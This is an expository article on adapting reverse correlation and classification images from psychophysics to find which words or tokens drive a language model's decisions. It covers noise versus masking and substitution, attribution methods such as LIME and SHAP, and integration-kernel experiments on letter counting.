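# Reverse correlation and token perturbation for finding which words drive a language model's decisions

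## How random variation in a stimulus reveals what an observer uses

Reverse correlation is an experimental method for finding which parts of a stimulus an observer uses to make a decision. The experimenter varies the stimulus at random over many trials, records the observer's response to each version, and then looks for the changes that tended to accompany each response. If people call a blurry photograph a cat more often when one patch is brighter, that patch influences their decision. The observer can be a person, a nerve cell or a computer program, since the method requires only stimuli and responses.

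This method suits large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because users of a commercial model can send it text and receive text, and sometimes probabilities, but cannot look inside. If such a model recommends refusing a loan application, the bank or its regulator may want to know which words in the application influenced the recommendation. The model will generate a reason on request, but that reason may not match what drove the answer. Varying the wording and recording how the recommendation changes gives evidence that doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

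Researchers developed reverse correlation on sounds and pictures. They can add any amount of random variation to these, but not to text. A picture experiment illustrates how much this difference matters.

### A picture experiment from start to finish

Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, describe an experiment they published with two colleagues in 2000. It used the Kanizsa square, an illusion in which four discs, each with a wedge cut out, sit at the corners of an empty region and the viewer sees a square whose sides are not drawn. Rotating the discs a little makes the square look slightly fat or thin. On each trial, the observer saw one of these two figures and answered "fat" or "thin".

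In an experiment of this type, the computer also adds noise to the image. For each pixel, it draws a separate random number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero and adds it to the pixel, which is equally likely to become slightly lighter or slightly darker. The figure stays visible, but the observer now makes mistakes. On some trials the noise happens to look a bit like the edge of a fat square, and the observer is then slightly more likely to answer "fat", whichever figure is really there.

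The experimenter saves the noise from every trial. With two signals, call them X and Y, and two responses, also X and Y, each trial falls into one of four classes. The experimenter averages the noise within each class and combines the four averages:

C = (N_XX + N_YX) − (N_XY + N_YY)

The first letter of each subscript gives the signal and the second gives the response, so N_XY is the average noise over all trials on which the observer saw X and answered Y. The result, C, is the classification image, a map with one weight for each pixel. A large positive weight marks a pixel where extra brightness went with the answer X, a large negative weight marks one where it went with Y, and a weight near zero marks one where it made no difference. *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* gives a simpler method that ignores which signal was present and subtracts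 the average noise for one answer from the average noise for the other. Keeping the four classes separate is still useful because the noise usually had to outweigh the signal to produce an error. The average noise on error trials therefore tends to be stronger, and a single pooled average would give those few trials little weight compared with the many correct ones.

The Kanizsa result shows that the method can reveal when observers rely on parts of a picture that hold no information about the right answer. The fat and thin figures differ physically only along the cut edges of the discs, so an ideal observer would put all its weight there. But the classification images of the people in the experiment had weight along one or two whole vertical sides of the illusory square, including the blank stretch between the discs. In a control condition, the discs all faced the same way so that no illusory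 square appeared, and the weight was on the edges of a single disc. A count of correct answers could not have revealed that the observers were using the blank stretch. With a language model that judges loan applications, the experimenter may be looking for exactly this kind of influence, such as that of a first name or postcode.

### Why the averages recover the observer's weights

So far this is an appealing recipe. What turns it into a measurement is a result about a simple model of the observer, which vision scientists call the linear observer or linear amplifier. The linear observer has a template T, a list of weights with one entry per pixel. It multiplies each pixel of the stimulus by its weight, adds up the products, adds some internal noise Z (the observer's own unreliability), and compares the total with a criterion a:

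s = (I + N) · T + Z

respond X if s ≥ a, otherwise Y

Here I is the signal, N is the noise that the experimenter added, and the dot stands for multiplying pixel by pixel and summing. For this observer, Murray and Gold report, the expected value of the classification image is proportional to the template:

E[C] = kT

The formula follows from splitting the noise on each trial into two parts. One part is the template scaled by a random amount. The other is the remainder, which has no overlap with the template and therefore contributes nothing to s. In Gaussian white noise the two parts are statistically independent. The response depends on the template-shaped part, the signal and the internal noise, all of which are independent of the remainder. So when the noise is averaged over trials that ended in the same response, the remainder averages out to zero and a multiple of the template is left.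 The multiple is positive for trials that ended in X, since a positive overlap with the template raises s, and negative for trials that ended in Y. Adding the X averages and subtracting the Y averages leaves kT, with k greater than zero.

The constant k depends on the observer's criterion and internal noise as well as on the strength of the added noise, so a classification image gives the relative sizes of the weights but not their absolute sizes. If two observers use the same template but one has more internal noise, their classification images will have the same shape but different amplitudes.

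One step needs Gaussian noise, and this matters a good deal for text. Consider an observer with only two pixels, a left one with weight 3 and a right one with weight 1, no internal noise and a criterion of zero. Let both signals be blank, so that only the noise counts. With Gaussian noise, the classification image has the correct ratio of 3 to 1. Now replace the Gaussian noise with a coin flip that sets each pixel to +1 or −1. The left pixel contributes +3 or −3 to the total and the right one +1 or −1, so the total always has the same sign as the left pixel. Among the trials that end in X, the right pixel is +1 half of the time and −1 the other half, so its estimated weight is zero. More trials would not help, because the right pixel never changes an answer under this noise, even though the observer does use it.

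Internal noise or a graded response can improve the estimate. Internal noise blurs the hard threshold. If the two-pixel observer has internal noise with a standard deviation of 3, the coin-flip experiment gives a ratio of about 4 to 1, which is still wrong but much closer to the true ratio of 3 to 1. With a graded response, the experimenter can observe the total s instead of only the answer. The average of s differs by 6 between trials with the left pixel up and trials with it down, and by 2 for the right pixel, which gives the correct ratio of 3 to 1.

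Physiologists met the same problem when they tried to replace artificial noise with photographs of natural scenes. *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* shows that reverse correlation gives the correct answer for any distribution of stimuli if the cell's probability of firing is a linear function of its input. If the response is nonlinear, as with a threshold, the non-Gaussian structure of natural scenes invalidates the method, though enough noise in the cell makes the threshold effectively linear and reduces the problem. Other sources often say the stimulus noise must be symmetric in every direction, as Gaussian white noise is, without mentioning the exception for linear responses. That exception matters for language models because random variation in text is never Gaussian.

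Real observers are not exactly linear. Murray and Gold defend the linear observer as a first-order approximation that accounts for many aspects of human performance, and as a reference case for interpreting departures from it. It seems fair to treat language models the same way, though with less confidence in how good the approximation is.

### From hearing research to neural networks

The method began in hearing research with a 1971 study by Ahumada and Lovell. Through the 1970s, physiologists developed closely related techniques for single nerve cells, averaging the stimuli that came just before a cell fired. *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* recounts that vision scientists made most of the later use of the method, starting with Ahumada's 1996 work on vernier acuity, the ability to judge whether two line segments are aligned. Murray's *Classification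 images* (2011) reviewed fifteen years of progress, including statistical tests for the maps, ways of using prior knowledge to reduce the number of unknowns, designs with more than two possible answers, a variant with multiplicative noise known as "bubbles", and extensions for nonlinear observers. Hearing researchers have since returned to the method. *FastACI*, by Osses, Le Bagousse and Varnet, provides a software toolbox for listening experiments in which the sounds vary randomly from trial to trial, typically because of added background noise.

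An artificial neural network is a convenient observer because it can be run on millions of trials without fatigue. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied the method to image classifiers almost unchanged. For networks that distinguished two handwritten digits (1 from 7, or 5 from 6), they mixed digits with noise and computed classification images from about 10 million trials. For a network that classified all ten digits with 99.2 percent accuracy, they used 1 million images of pure noise and averaged the ones that the network put in each class. The averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise by eye, and the shapes began to emerge after as few as 10,000 images.

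The maps' resemblance to digits is evidently not a reliable measure of how much information they hold about the decision. Borji and Lin used the maps as a crude classifier, assigning each test digit to the map it overlapped most, and got 25.8 percent right, against 10 percent by chance. When they repeated the test with maps from logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the maps did not look like digits at all but classified 47.6 percent correctly.

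Their most persuasive test had a known answer. In the training data, they added a small cross to the top-left corner of half the zeros and relabelled those zeros as ones, so that the trained network would use the cross as a cue. The classification images had a strong peak exactly where the cross had been. An average of the network's gradients, which requires access to the network's internals, showed the spot only faintly.

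The method did much worse on harder images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 1 million noise images produced maps that did not resemble the objects, though they still classified 23.7 percent of test images correctly. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Borji and Lin used noise with some built-in image structure. After another million samples, the best network's maps reached 0.18 percent accuracy, where chance is 0.1 percent. That network assigned no samples to 564 of the classes. A classifier of natural photographs gives noise a narrow range of labels, and an experimenter learns nothing about a class the classifier never chooses. Structured noise did help with the digits, where using samples from a briefly trained image generator reduced the number of stimuli to around 100. However, using structured noise means the experimenter has put some of the expected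 answer into the stimuli.

The technique also works on inputs other than images. In 2021 a French group reported testing it on three classifiers: a neural network for handwritten digits, a support vector machine that separated speech from music, and a random forest that sorted sleep recordings into sleep stages. They perturbed the input with additive or multiplicative noise and recovered interpretable features in all three cases. *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* (Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues, 2024) then used the technique to study how sleep loss affects the voice. Twenty-two women read aloud from *The Count of Monte Cristo* before and after two nights of at most three hours' sleep, and a classifier learned to tell the two sets of recordings apart. The researchers perturbed its input over thousands of trials and averaged the perturbations that went with correct classifications.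 They found two kinds of cue: slow modulations related to the rhythm and melody of speech, and spectral features related to voice quality. The proportions of the two varied widely from woman to woman.

This application is more typical than the planted cross because nobody knew the right answer beforehand. Thoret and colleagues had some outside support, since the rhythm-and-melody cue correlated with how sleepy the women said they felt, though voice quality did not. But the classifier scored 77 percent when training and test recordings came from the same pool of women, and only 56 percent, barely above chance, on women it had not been trained on. A classification image describes the classifier that produced it, whether or not that classifier has learned anything general about tired voices.

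### What changes when the stimulus is text

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, a step that *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes formally. To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

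The same method can treat a language model as an observer that chooses between answers. For example, *Human Interest or Conflict?* (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, definitions of five ways a television programme can frame a story, followed by a transcript, and asked which fitted best. The model assigned a probability to each option, and the researchers took the most probable one as its choice.

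With two possible answers, A and B, the natural quantity to record is the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities:

decision score = log p(A) − log p(B)

The score is zero when the two answers are equally likely, positive when A is more likely and negative when B is. Suppose a model gives "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 spread over other tokens. The score is log(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69. If removing the word "never" from "has never missed a payment" changes the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.8, the score falls to about −2.08. A record of the answers alone would show that the decision flipped, but the score also measures the size of the change and detects changes too small to flip the decision.

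The score corresponds to s in the linear observer, the total before the threshold, which vision scientists have never been able to observe directly in a person. It is useful because, as the two-pixel example showed, the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian when the total is available and close to linear in the stimulus. Some commercial services limit access to the score by returning only the most likely tokens with their probabilities. Others return only text, so the experimenter has to go back to counting answers.

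The difficulty lies in the input, because a pixel can get one percent brighter but a sentence cannot gain one percent of a word. The tokens next to "never" in the model's vocabulary list are not slight variations of "never". *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that the model maps each token to an embedding vector, a list of numbers that can be changed slightly, as a pixel can. One could in principle add Gaussian noise to this vector, but that requires access to the model's internals, which most users lack, and the noisy vector would no longer correspond to any word a person could write.

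So the experimenter has to make discrete changes, such as deleting, masking or replacing a word, or rewriting a phrase. These changes lack two properties of Gaussian noise. The first is that the noise can be made small. A vision scientist who suspects that an observer is not linear can reduce the noise, because almost any smooth system responds nearly linearly to small enough changes. Changing fewer words at a time helps, but it doesn't make each change smaller, and a single "not" can reverse the meaning of everything after it.

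The other lost property is that the noise is centred on the original. Brighter and darker specks cancel out over many trials, so the variants average to the original picture. Random deletion only ever removes words, so its variants are not centred on the original sentence. Substitution avoids this problem, but the experimenter has to choose the replacement words. "Has always missed a payment", "has rarely missed a payment" and "has purple missed a payment" all replace "never", and there is no reason to expect all three to change the score by the same amount. The weight estimated for "never" is therefore relative to whatever replaced it. Keeping or dropping a word at random is also the same kind of coin flip that made the right-hand pixel vanish, so an experimenter who can record only the model's answers may find no effect for a word that the model does use.

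Apparently no one has published a study that applies reverse correlation to text under that name. Many machine-learning studies delete or mask words at random and fit a simple model to the results, but this work developed separately and mostly without the linear observer or its guarantees. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) come closest to a classification-image experiment on a language model in *Counting on Thinking*. They showed seven models a random series of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two target letters had occurred more often. Then they regressed the difference between the models' scores for the two answers on the letters at each position. The resulting weights, which they call integration kernels, a term from the neuroscience of decision-making, were much larger for the last few letters when the models answered immediately, and nearly equal across positions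 when the models reasoned first.

That design avoids the trouble with words by using letters with assigned numerical values, which the words of a loan application don't have. A letter counts as +1 if it is one target, −1 if it is the other and 0 if it is anything else, so the random variation is balanced around zero and Xue and colleagues know the correct weights.

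## Choosing what the weights should measure

A loan application has no correct weights, unlike the letter task that Xue and colleagues used, so the experimenter must first decide what a weight for the word "nurse" would mean. It could be how much "nurse" contributed to this particular recommendation, or how much "nurse" shifts the recommendation relative to other words that might have stood in its place. Hiding words measures the first quantity and swapping them measures the second, and the two can differ even in sign. Vision scientists faced a similar problem when they argued over whether to add noise to a picture or hide parts of it.

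### Hiding parts of a picture

Gosselin and Schyns introduced the bubbles method in 2001. The observer sees a picture through a few soft-edged holes, which the computer places at random on each trial. The experimenter adds up the hole patterns from all trials with a correct answer and divides that sum by the sum over all trials. The result, called a bubbles image, has high values at the places that helped the observer answer correctly. A classification image includes any place that influenced the answer, whether or not it helped.

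Murray and Gold worked out what a bubbles image measures for a linear observer. The random pattern now multiplies the picture. If W is the pattern of holes, with 1 for a fully visible pixel and 0 for a hidden one, the observer's total is

s = (I ∘ W) · T + Z = W · (T ∘ I) + Z

where ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The second form is the same sum in a different order. It shows that the observer responds to the holes as if its template were T ∘ I, the true template multiplied by the picture. When the signal is X, a correct answer needs a high total, so correct trials tend to have holes where T ∘ I_X is large. When the signal is Y, a correct answer needs a low total, and the holes tend to fall where T ∘ I_Y is small. For an observer with no bias towards either answer, the two kinds of trial combine to give

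E[B] = u + v · (b ∗ b ∗ (T ∘ (I_X − I_Y)))

Here b is the shape of one hole, ∗ means blurring, and u and v are constants that depend on the observer's accuracy and internal noise. The blur appears twice because each hole exposes a whole patch to the observer, and the experimenter then averages patches instead of the points at their centres.

The factor I_X − I_Y removes a lot of information. Suppose an observer has weights of 2, 3 and 0 at three places, and the two signals differ by 1, 0 and 1 there. Ignoring the blur and the constants, the classification image is 2, 3, 0 and the bubbles image is 2, 0, 0. The observer relies most on the second place and ignores the third, but the bubbles image is 0 at both. The bubbles image can be calculated from the classification image, but not the reverse. Murray and Gold concluded that the bubbles method is superfluous for linear observers.

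They pointed out that it is hard to know what the method measures for other observers. In some vernier tasks, one of the two line segments never moves. That segment carries no information about the right answer by itself, so the formula predicts a zero there. It would probably still show up in a bubbles image, because people need it to judge where the other segment is.

### Whether fragments change the observer's strategy

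Murray and Gold also worried, more practically, that people who see only fragments may approach the task differently. They tested this with the fat and thin Kanizsa squares. Three undergraduates each did two or three one-hour sessions of 1,200 to 1,500 trials. Some blocks used the illusory square and others used the control figures without it. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the computer kept accuracy near 71 percent by changing the number of holes, which averaged 30.

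With the control figures, all three observers used two or three discs, whereas observers in the noise experiment had used only one. They apparently relied on whichever piece was visible on a given trial. With the illusory square, one of the three used a single disc instead of whole sides. The bubbles images were also blank between the discs, because an empty region seen through a hole is still empty, so this experiment could not have revealed that people use the blank region between discs.

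The holes are still the most likely explanation, even though there were only three observers and they are being compared with different people who saw black discs with a much smaller rotation. Murray had repeated the single-disc result with five more people, and the noise results also held with white discs and larger rotations.

Gosselin and Schyns had already checked for this problem in an experiment on faces. People identified faces about as accurately from the parts the bubbles method marked as helpful as from whole faces, and much less accurately from the remaining parts. Murray and Gold thought this was weak evidence because, if a face has several features that are each enough to identify it, a person may normally use one or two and switch to the others when holes expose them, with no change in accuracy.

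In their published reply, Gosselin and Schyns argued that the linear observer is too simple to set standards for research on how people categorise what they see. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*, answered that many nonlinear systems are nearly linear over a narrow range of stimuli, and that nobody had analysed the bubbles method with any other model. Gosselin and Schyns have a point, because this defence works for faint noise, which changes the picture only slightly, but the bubbles method hides most of the picture.

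Their second argument was that single-pixel holes would remove the blur, and dividing by I_X − I_Y would then recover the template wherever the signals differ. Murray and Gold replied that observers often use places where the signals don't differ, such as irrelevant landmarks and the moments before and after a stimulus. Where the difference is small but not zero, the division would also magnify the statistical noise until the estimate was useless.

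Gosselin and Schyns also ran new face experiments. One compared the two methods directly and found that people used roughly similar strategies with both. Murray and Gold objected that the calculation assumed a single template, when a task with many faces needs one for each face. In another experiment, people needed steadily less contrast as the number of holes rose, which Gosselin and Schyns took as a sign that people's strategy stayed constant. Murray and Gold found this plausible but unproven, and noted that the experiment used 400 to 700 tiny holes, while earlier experiments had used about 25 larger ones.

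The Kanizsa experiment shows that fragments can change an observer's strategy, and the face experiments suggest that they don't always. The two sides also came close to agreeing on a remedy. Murray and Gold had proposed multiplying each pixel by a random number close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so that the whole picture stays visible, and they accepted that many tiny holes would have much the same effect. Text has no equivalent, and the closest an experimenter can get is to hide only a few words at a time.

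Classification images can also miss features that observers use. In *Reinterpreting Behavioral Receptive Fields*, Keane, Lu and colleagues (2013) used fat and thin rectangles that became visible as ovals passed behind them. Dark ovals make such a rectangle look slightly lighter than its background, and light ovals make it look darker. With dark ovals, light noise near the sides led to more "fat" answers, and with light ovals the effect reversed. When the ovals were half dark and half light, the map was blank, even if the rectangle had drawn edges. Observers were clearly using those edges, since they could do the task at lower contrast with them. Keane and colleagues concluded that the stripes in the original Kanizsa maps mark the shape's surface, which the observer mentally fills in, and not its contours. A map of weights therefore shows where variation changed the answers, but not why. Xue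 and colleagues similarly describe their letter-counting weights as a summary of how input maps to answer under their protocol, not as an estimate of a counter inside the model.

### The same result for words

A very simple text observer makes it possible to see what hiding and swapping words each measure. A bag-of-words observer ignores word order and adds up one weight for each word in the text:

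f(x) = c + Σ β(w) · x(w)

Here x(w) is 1 if word w is in the text and 0 if it isn't, β(w) is the word's weight, and c is a constant. This is the linear observer with words in place of pixels. A method that gives confusing results for a model this simple is unlikely to give clear results for modern language models, which are all more complex.

Suppose the experimenter masks words at random. A mask pattern z has a 1 for each word kept and a 0 for each word removed, and the score becomes

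f(z) = c + Σ β(w) · x(w) · z(w)

If the experimenter removes each word independently of the others, the average score with w kept minus the average with w removed is β(w) · x(w), the word's weight times its presence. This is the product T ∘ I from the bubbles formula. It equals the word's weight if the word is in the text and zero if it isn't, whatever its weight. If an application doesn't mention bankruptcy, masking its words can't show that the model would have penalised a mention of it.

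Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved a version of this for LIME, a popular program that deletes random words from a text and fits a linear model to the responses. They studied a linear classifier whose inputs are the words' TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in this document and rare in others. LIME's estimate for a word was about 1.36 times the classifier's coefficient times the word's TF-IDF value. The factor of 1.36 arises because the classifier rescales every document to the same length, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. They also note that words outside the original text never enter the calculation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define their method, SHAP, by three properties, one of which requires that a feature missing from the input receive a weight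 of exactly zero.

Now suppose the experimenter fills a slot in the text with a word drawn at random from a replacement pool, in which word v has probability q(v). The other slots vary too, but independently, so their contribution averages out. The average score when the slot holds w, minus the average over all trials, is

β(w) − Σ q(v) · β(v)

or the word's weight minus the average weight of the pool. The table works this out for "The applicant is a nurse", with invented weights and pools of three equally likely words.

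| Word | True weight | Masking | Pool: surgeon, nurse, waiter | Pool: nurse, waiter, gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surgeon | +0.9 | no estimate | +0.4 | not in pool |
| nurse | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.7 |
| waiter | +0.1 | no estimate | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| gambler | −1.2 | no estimate | not in pool | −1.0 |

"Nurse" has no effect in a pool with "surgeon" and "waiter" but a large effect in a pool with "waiter" and "gambler". The effect of "waiter" changes sign between the two pools. Only the differences between words are stable, with "nurse" 0.4 above "waiter" in both pools.

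More trials cannot remove this dependence. If we add 1 to the weight of every word in the pool and subtract 1 from c, every text that fills the slot keeps the same score, so no set of responses could distinguish the two observers. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) makes the related point that any linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters, counting the constant, so one number per input cannot summarise it. An experimenter who wants a fixed zero can add "no word" to the pool as an option, but this brings back texts with gaps in them.

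Lundberg and Lee give the same result for any linear model with independent inputs, where a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) restates it for models with several outputs and adds that the other features' values don't affect that contribution. To make the inputs independent in text, the experimenter must draw each slot's word without regard to its neighbours, which produces some odd sentences.

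Research on explaining neural networks also distinguishes the rate at which an input changes the output from the input's total contribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates this with two investments that return 1.05 and 10 per unit invested. If someone puts 1,000 units into the first and 10 into the second, the first returns 1,050 and the second only 100, but the next unit would earn more in the second. For language models, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls the rate "sensitivity" and the rate times the input "saliency", and recommends keeping them distinct.

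People sometimes choose between the two without noticing, by adopting requirements that seem reasonable. Two such requirements are that the contributions of all features add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline input, and that a feature with no effect get zero. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show that for a linear model these requirements, with one further condition, force each feature's contribution to be its weight times its distance from the baseline. They consider the requirements too restrictive for that reason.

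If an applicant asks which parts of her application led to the refusal, masking is the more direct way to estimate their contributions. To find out whether a waiter with the same finances would have fared better, the experimenter has to put "waiter" into the text.

### One text or many

The experimenter must also decide which texts the weights should cover. Weights from random variants of one application can explain the recommendation for that application, but not how the model treats nurses in general, because in a real language model the effect of "nurse" can depend on the rest of the application.

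For general claims there is a ready-made quantity from political science. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between profiles, such as those of two candidates for office, whose attributes the researcher sets at random. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the usual target, the average marginal component effect, as follows:

AMCE = average over a of [ Y(ℓ, a) − Y(ℓ₀, a) ]

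Y is the probability that respondents choose a profile, ℓ is the attribute level of interest, ℓ₀ is a reference level, and a stands for all the other attributes. The effect is relative to ℓ₀, just as a substitution weight is relative to its pool.

A weight also depends on how often each combination of other attributes occurs. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026), which examines whether language models can stand in for human respondents, defines its effects for a particular randomisation distribution. For example, mentioning a pension might raise the approval score by 0.5 for older applicants and lower it by 0.5 for younger ones. If the experimenter generates equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero, even though the pension changes the score in both groups. If four-fifths of the applicants are older, the average is +0.3. A regulator would want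 the mix to resemble the bank's actual customers.

### Words, sentences or attributes

A weight measures the effect of whatever the experimenter varies as a unit. For example, if "good" occurs ten times in a review, LIME deletes all ten together, so the weight for "good" measures their combined effect and can't show which occurrence mattered.

If each word gets its own weight, the experimenter can separate the effect of "never" from that of "missed", but a 200-word application then has up to 200 weights to estimate, and many of them mean little alone. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses whole sentences instead, on the grounds that token-level results are too noisy for people to interpret. It trains a separate model to score how well each sentence of a prompt fits each sentence of the response. Sentence weights are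 easier to read, but opposite effects within a sentence can cancel. For a bag-of-words observer, a sentence's weight is the sum of its words' weights, so "She lost her job in March but soon found a better one" might get a weight near zero although both halves moved the score.

A third option is to measure the effects of described attributes. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) presents language models with sets of five hotels and randomly varies each hotel's rating, number of reviews, price and other features. It then regresses the models' choices on these attributes and on each hotel's position in the list. This design supports statements such as "a higher rating raises the chance of a recommendation by so many percentage points", which a hotel owner can use directly. However, the model receives the attributes as words, so if the experimenter always expresses a low price with the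 same phrase, the estimate combines the effects of the phrase and the price.

### A score or a choice

The last decision is whether to record the model's decision score or its final choice from each response. Recording the score gives the correct weights for a bag-of-words observer under any random masking. If final choices are recorded, a word's measured effect depends on how close the decision already was. Suppose a word adds 0.5 to the score, and the model picks one of two answers at random according to their probabilities. The word raises the chance of approval from 50 to 62 percent if the score was 0, but only from 98.2 to 98.9 percent if it was 4.

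Murray and Gold's proof has the same problem. Because a hole pattern is made of on-off noise rather than Gaussian noise, they had to assume that each pixel contributes only a little to the total, and they say that tasks in which a few small elements determine the answer need a different treatment. Judging a text in which the word "never" determines the answer is such a task. If the service provides probabilities, the score is therefore the better record for finding out what influences the model.

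Choices are the right thing to record when the question is about outcomes. A bank's customers are approved or refused, so a word that shifts the score without changing any decisions does them no harm. The hotel audit therefore reports effects as percentage-point changes in the probability of being chosen, with a choice model on the log-odds scale as a secondary analysis. Bubbles experiments instead record whether the answer was correct, which works for exam questions but not for a loan recommendation with no agreed right answer.

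When a model writes free text, there may be no pair of answers to compare. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) therefore treats the output as a probability distribution over responses. It defines a token's importance as the expected distance between the distributions before and after a small change to the token, divided by the size of the change. This works for any kind of output, but a distance has no sign, so it can show that a word like "never" affects the output but not in which direction.

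## Building random sequences in which every item is controlled

An experimenter who writes the whole stimulus avoids most of the difficulties with natural text. She can draw items from a short list, put them in random order and know exactly how often each one occurs at each position. She removes no words, so she doesn't have to choose replacements. The letter-counting experiment by Xue and colleagues is the clearest example of this with language models.

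### The letter-counting task

Each game had two target letters drawn at random from the alphabet, such as E and H. The prompt described a psychophysics experiment, instructed the model to count both targets and ignore other letters, and gave the expected proportions, such as 0.55 and 0.45. The letters then arrived one per turn. After every letter except the last, the experimenters inserted "WAIT" as the model's reply so that the model always received the full sequence. After the last letter, the model had to name one of the targets.

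Xue and colleagues ran this last step twice from the same conversation. In one run the model answered immediately, and in the other it could first generate up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Sampling settings also changed between the runs for three of the seven models. Apart from that, any difference between the runs must come from what happened between the last letter and the answer.

For each run they recorded the decision score, pooling different spellings of the same answer, such as "E" and "e". In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found that a small model's score difference rose roughly linearly with the strength of the evidence in three visual tasks, which gives some reason to trust this measure. They also point out that a deterministic model always gives the same scores for the same input, so variation between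 trials has to come from the stimuli.

The analysis is a regression of the score on the letters:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T + error

Here y is the decision score, xᵢ is the code (+1, −1 or 0) for the letter at position i, T is the length of the sequence and b is any constant preference. The weights w₁ to w_T form the integration kernel. Each E counts the same wherever it occurs, so a model that follows the instructions has equal weights at all positions.

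With 40 letters there are 40 weights to estimate, and Xue and colleagues had 200 sequences per condition. They used ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (y − predicted y)² + λ Σ wᵢ²

where the first sum runs over trials and the second over positions. The second term penalises large weights, which steadies the estimates when data are scarce. They fixed λ at 1 and did not penalise b. This is a mild penalty, since with 200 trials and codes of +1 and −1 it shrinks the weights by no more than about 2 percent. A flat kernel in this experiment is therefore not a product of the penalty.

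In the baseline condition, the computer shuffled 22 copies of one target with 18 of the other, so the codes always added up to +4 or −4 and the letters were not independent. An E at one position makes an E at any other position slightly less likely, and the correlation between two positions is about −0.015. If the experimenters had subtracted average sequences, as in a classification image, a model that used only the last letter would have appeared to give all the others a tiny negative weight. Regression avoids this because it estimates each position's effect with the others held fixed.

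Six further conditions changed the length to 20 or 60 letters, changed the difference between the two counts, or made a fifth of the letters distractors, which were neither target. Each model therefore had 1,400 sequences and gave 2,800 answers. The kernel fits included a sequence only if scores for both targets were available in both runs. This rule affected three models whose scores came from a service that returned only the 20 most likely tokens. One of them, Nemotron, kept 156 of its 200 sequences in the baseline condition. It probably favoured one answer strongly in the excluded sequences, so its kernel may understate how decisive it was.

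### What reasoning and feedback did to the weights

Without reasoning, the models were bad at this task. Xue and colleagues measured performance by the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, which is 0.69 for an even guess. The average over the seven models stayed close to 0.69, but was above it, which is worse than guessing evenly, in all but the two conditions with the largest relative difference between the counts. Longer sequences were harder even though their counts differed by more.

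The kernels show that the direct answers went wrong by weighting the letters unevenly, with heavy weight on the last few, a small peak at the first and little weight in between. Psychologists call extra weight on late items recency and extra weight on early items primacy. Recency appeared in all seven conditions. Reasoning before answering made the kernels nearly flat and improved performance at every length.

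Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) found partial support in a different task. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, people and models pressed four buttons to find the one that usually showed red. The researchers fitted a memory parameter that is zero if all evidence counts equally, positive if the player forgets old evidence and negative if early evidence dominates. In eight models tested at low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning generally moved the parameter towards zero. But the weaker models erred in both directions, and one, gpt-oss-20b, gave too much weight to early evidence at low effort. Reasoning seems to make the weights more even in both tasks, but the extra weight on recent items in direct answers may be specific to letter counting.

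Xue and colleagues also tested whether practice helped. The models played ten 20-letter games in one conversation without reasoning, and were told after each game whether their answer was correct. Over the ten games, they gave less probability to the correct answer but became more confident overall. The kernels also changed between the first three games and the last three. After correction for testing 20 positions, only the final letter showed a significant individual change, with its weight increasing.

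It is hard to say what caused this. The conversation grew longer with each game, so an effect of length could look like an effect of feedback. The models could also answer before the last letter in this version, and did so in about 12 percent of games. The kernel fits exclude those games, so they describe only games in which the model waited. Whatever the cause, the models had not learned to count after ten rounds of feedback.

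### Integration kernels in people and animals

The method comes from research on how people and animals accumulate evidence. *A divisive model of evidence accumulation explains uneven weighting of evidence* (2020), by Keung, Hagen and Wilson, describes a close forerunner of the letter task, which Wilson also worked on. Participants heard 20 clicks in one second, each in the left or right ear, and then said which ear had received more. The researchers again coded each item as +1 or −1. Because participants gave a choice rather than a score, the researchers used logistic regression, which models the log-odds of answering "left" as a weighted sum of the clicks.

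Of 133 people, 71 gave most weight to the middle of the sequence, 41 to the beginning and 5 to the end, while 16 weighted all clicks about equally. Uneven weighting accounted for roughly 27 percent of their errors. Other laboratories have found that rats weight evidence evenly across the sequence and that monkeys weight early evidence much more heavily.

The pattern in the models' direct answers was the rarest one among these people. That comparison is only suggestive, because a second of clicks is very different from a 40-turn conversation and Xue and colleagues tested no people. Human kernels also change with the details of the task. *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism* (Bronfman, Brezis and Usher, 2016) reports an experiment in which people judged which of two flickering discs was brighter overall. When the stimulus lasted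 one or two seconds, its early part had the most influence, but at three seconds both the beginning and the end had extra weight.

### Height and shape

The kernels were also higher after reasoning. A kernel's height depends on the range of the scores and the design of the sequences, as well as on how the model treats a letter, so the increase alone doesn't show that each letter mattered more.

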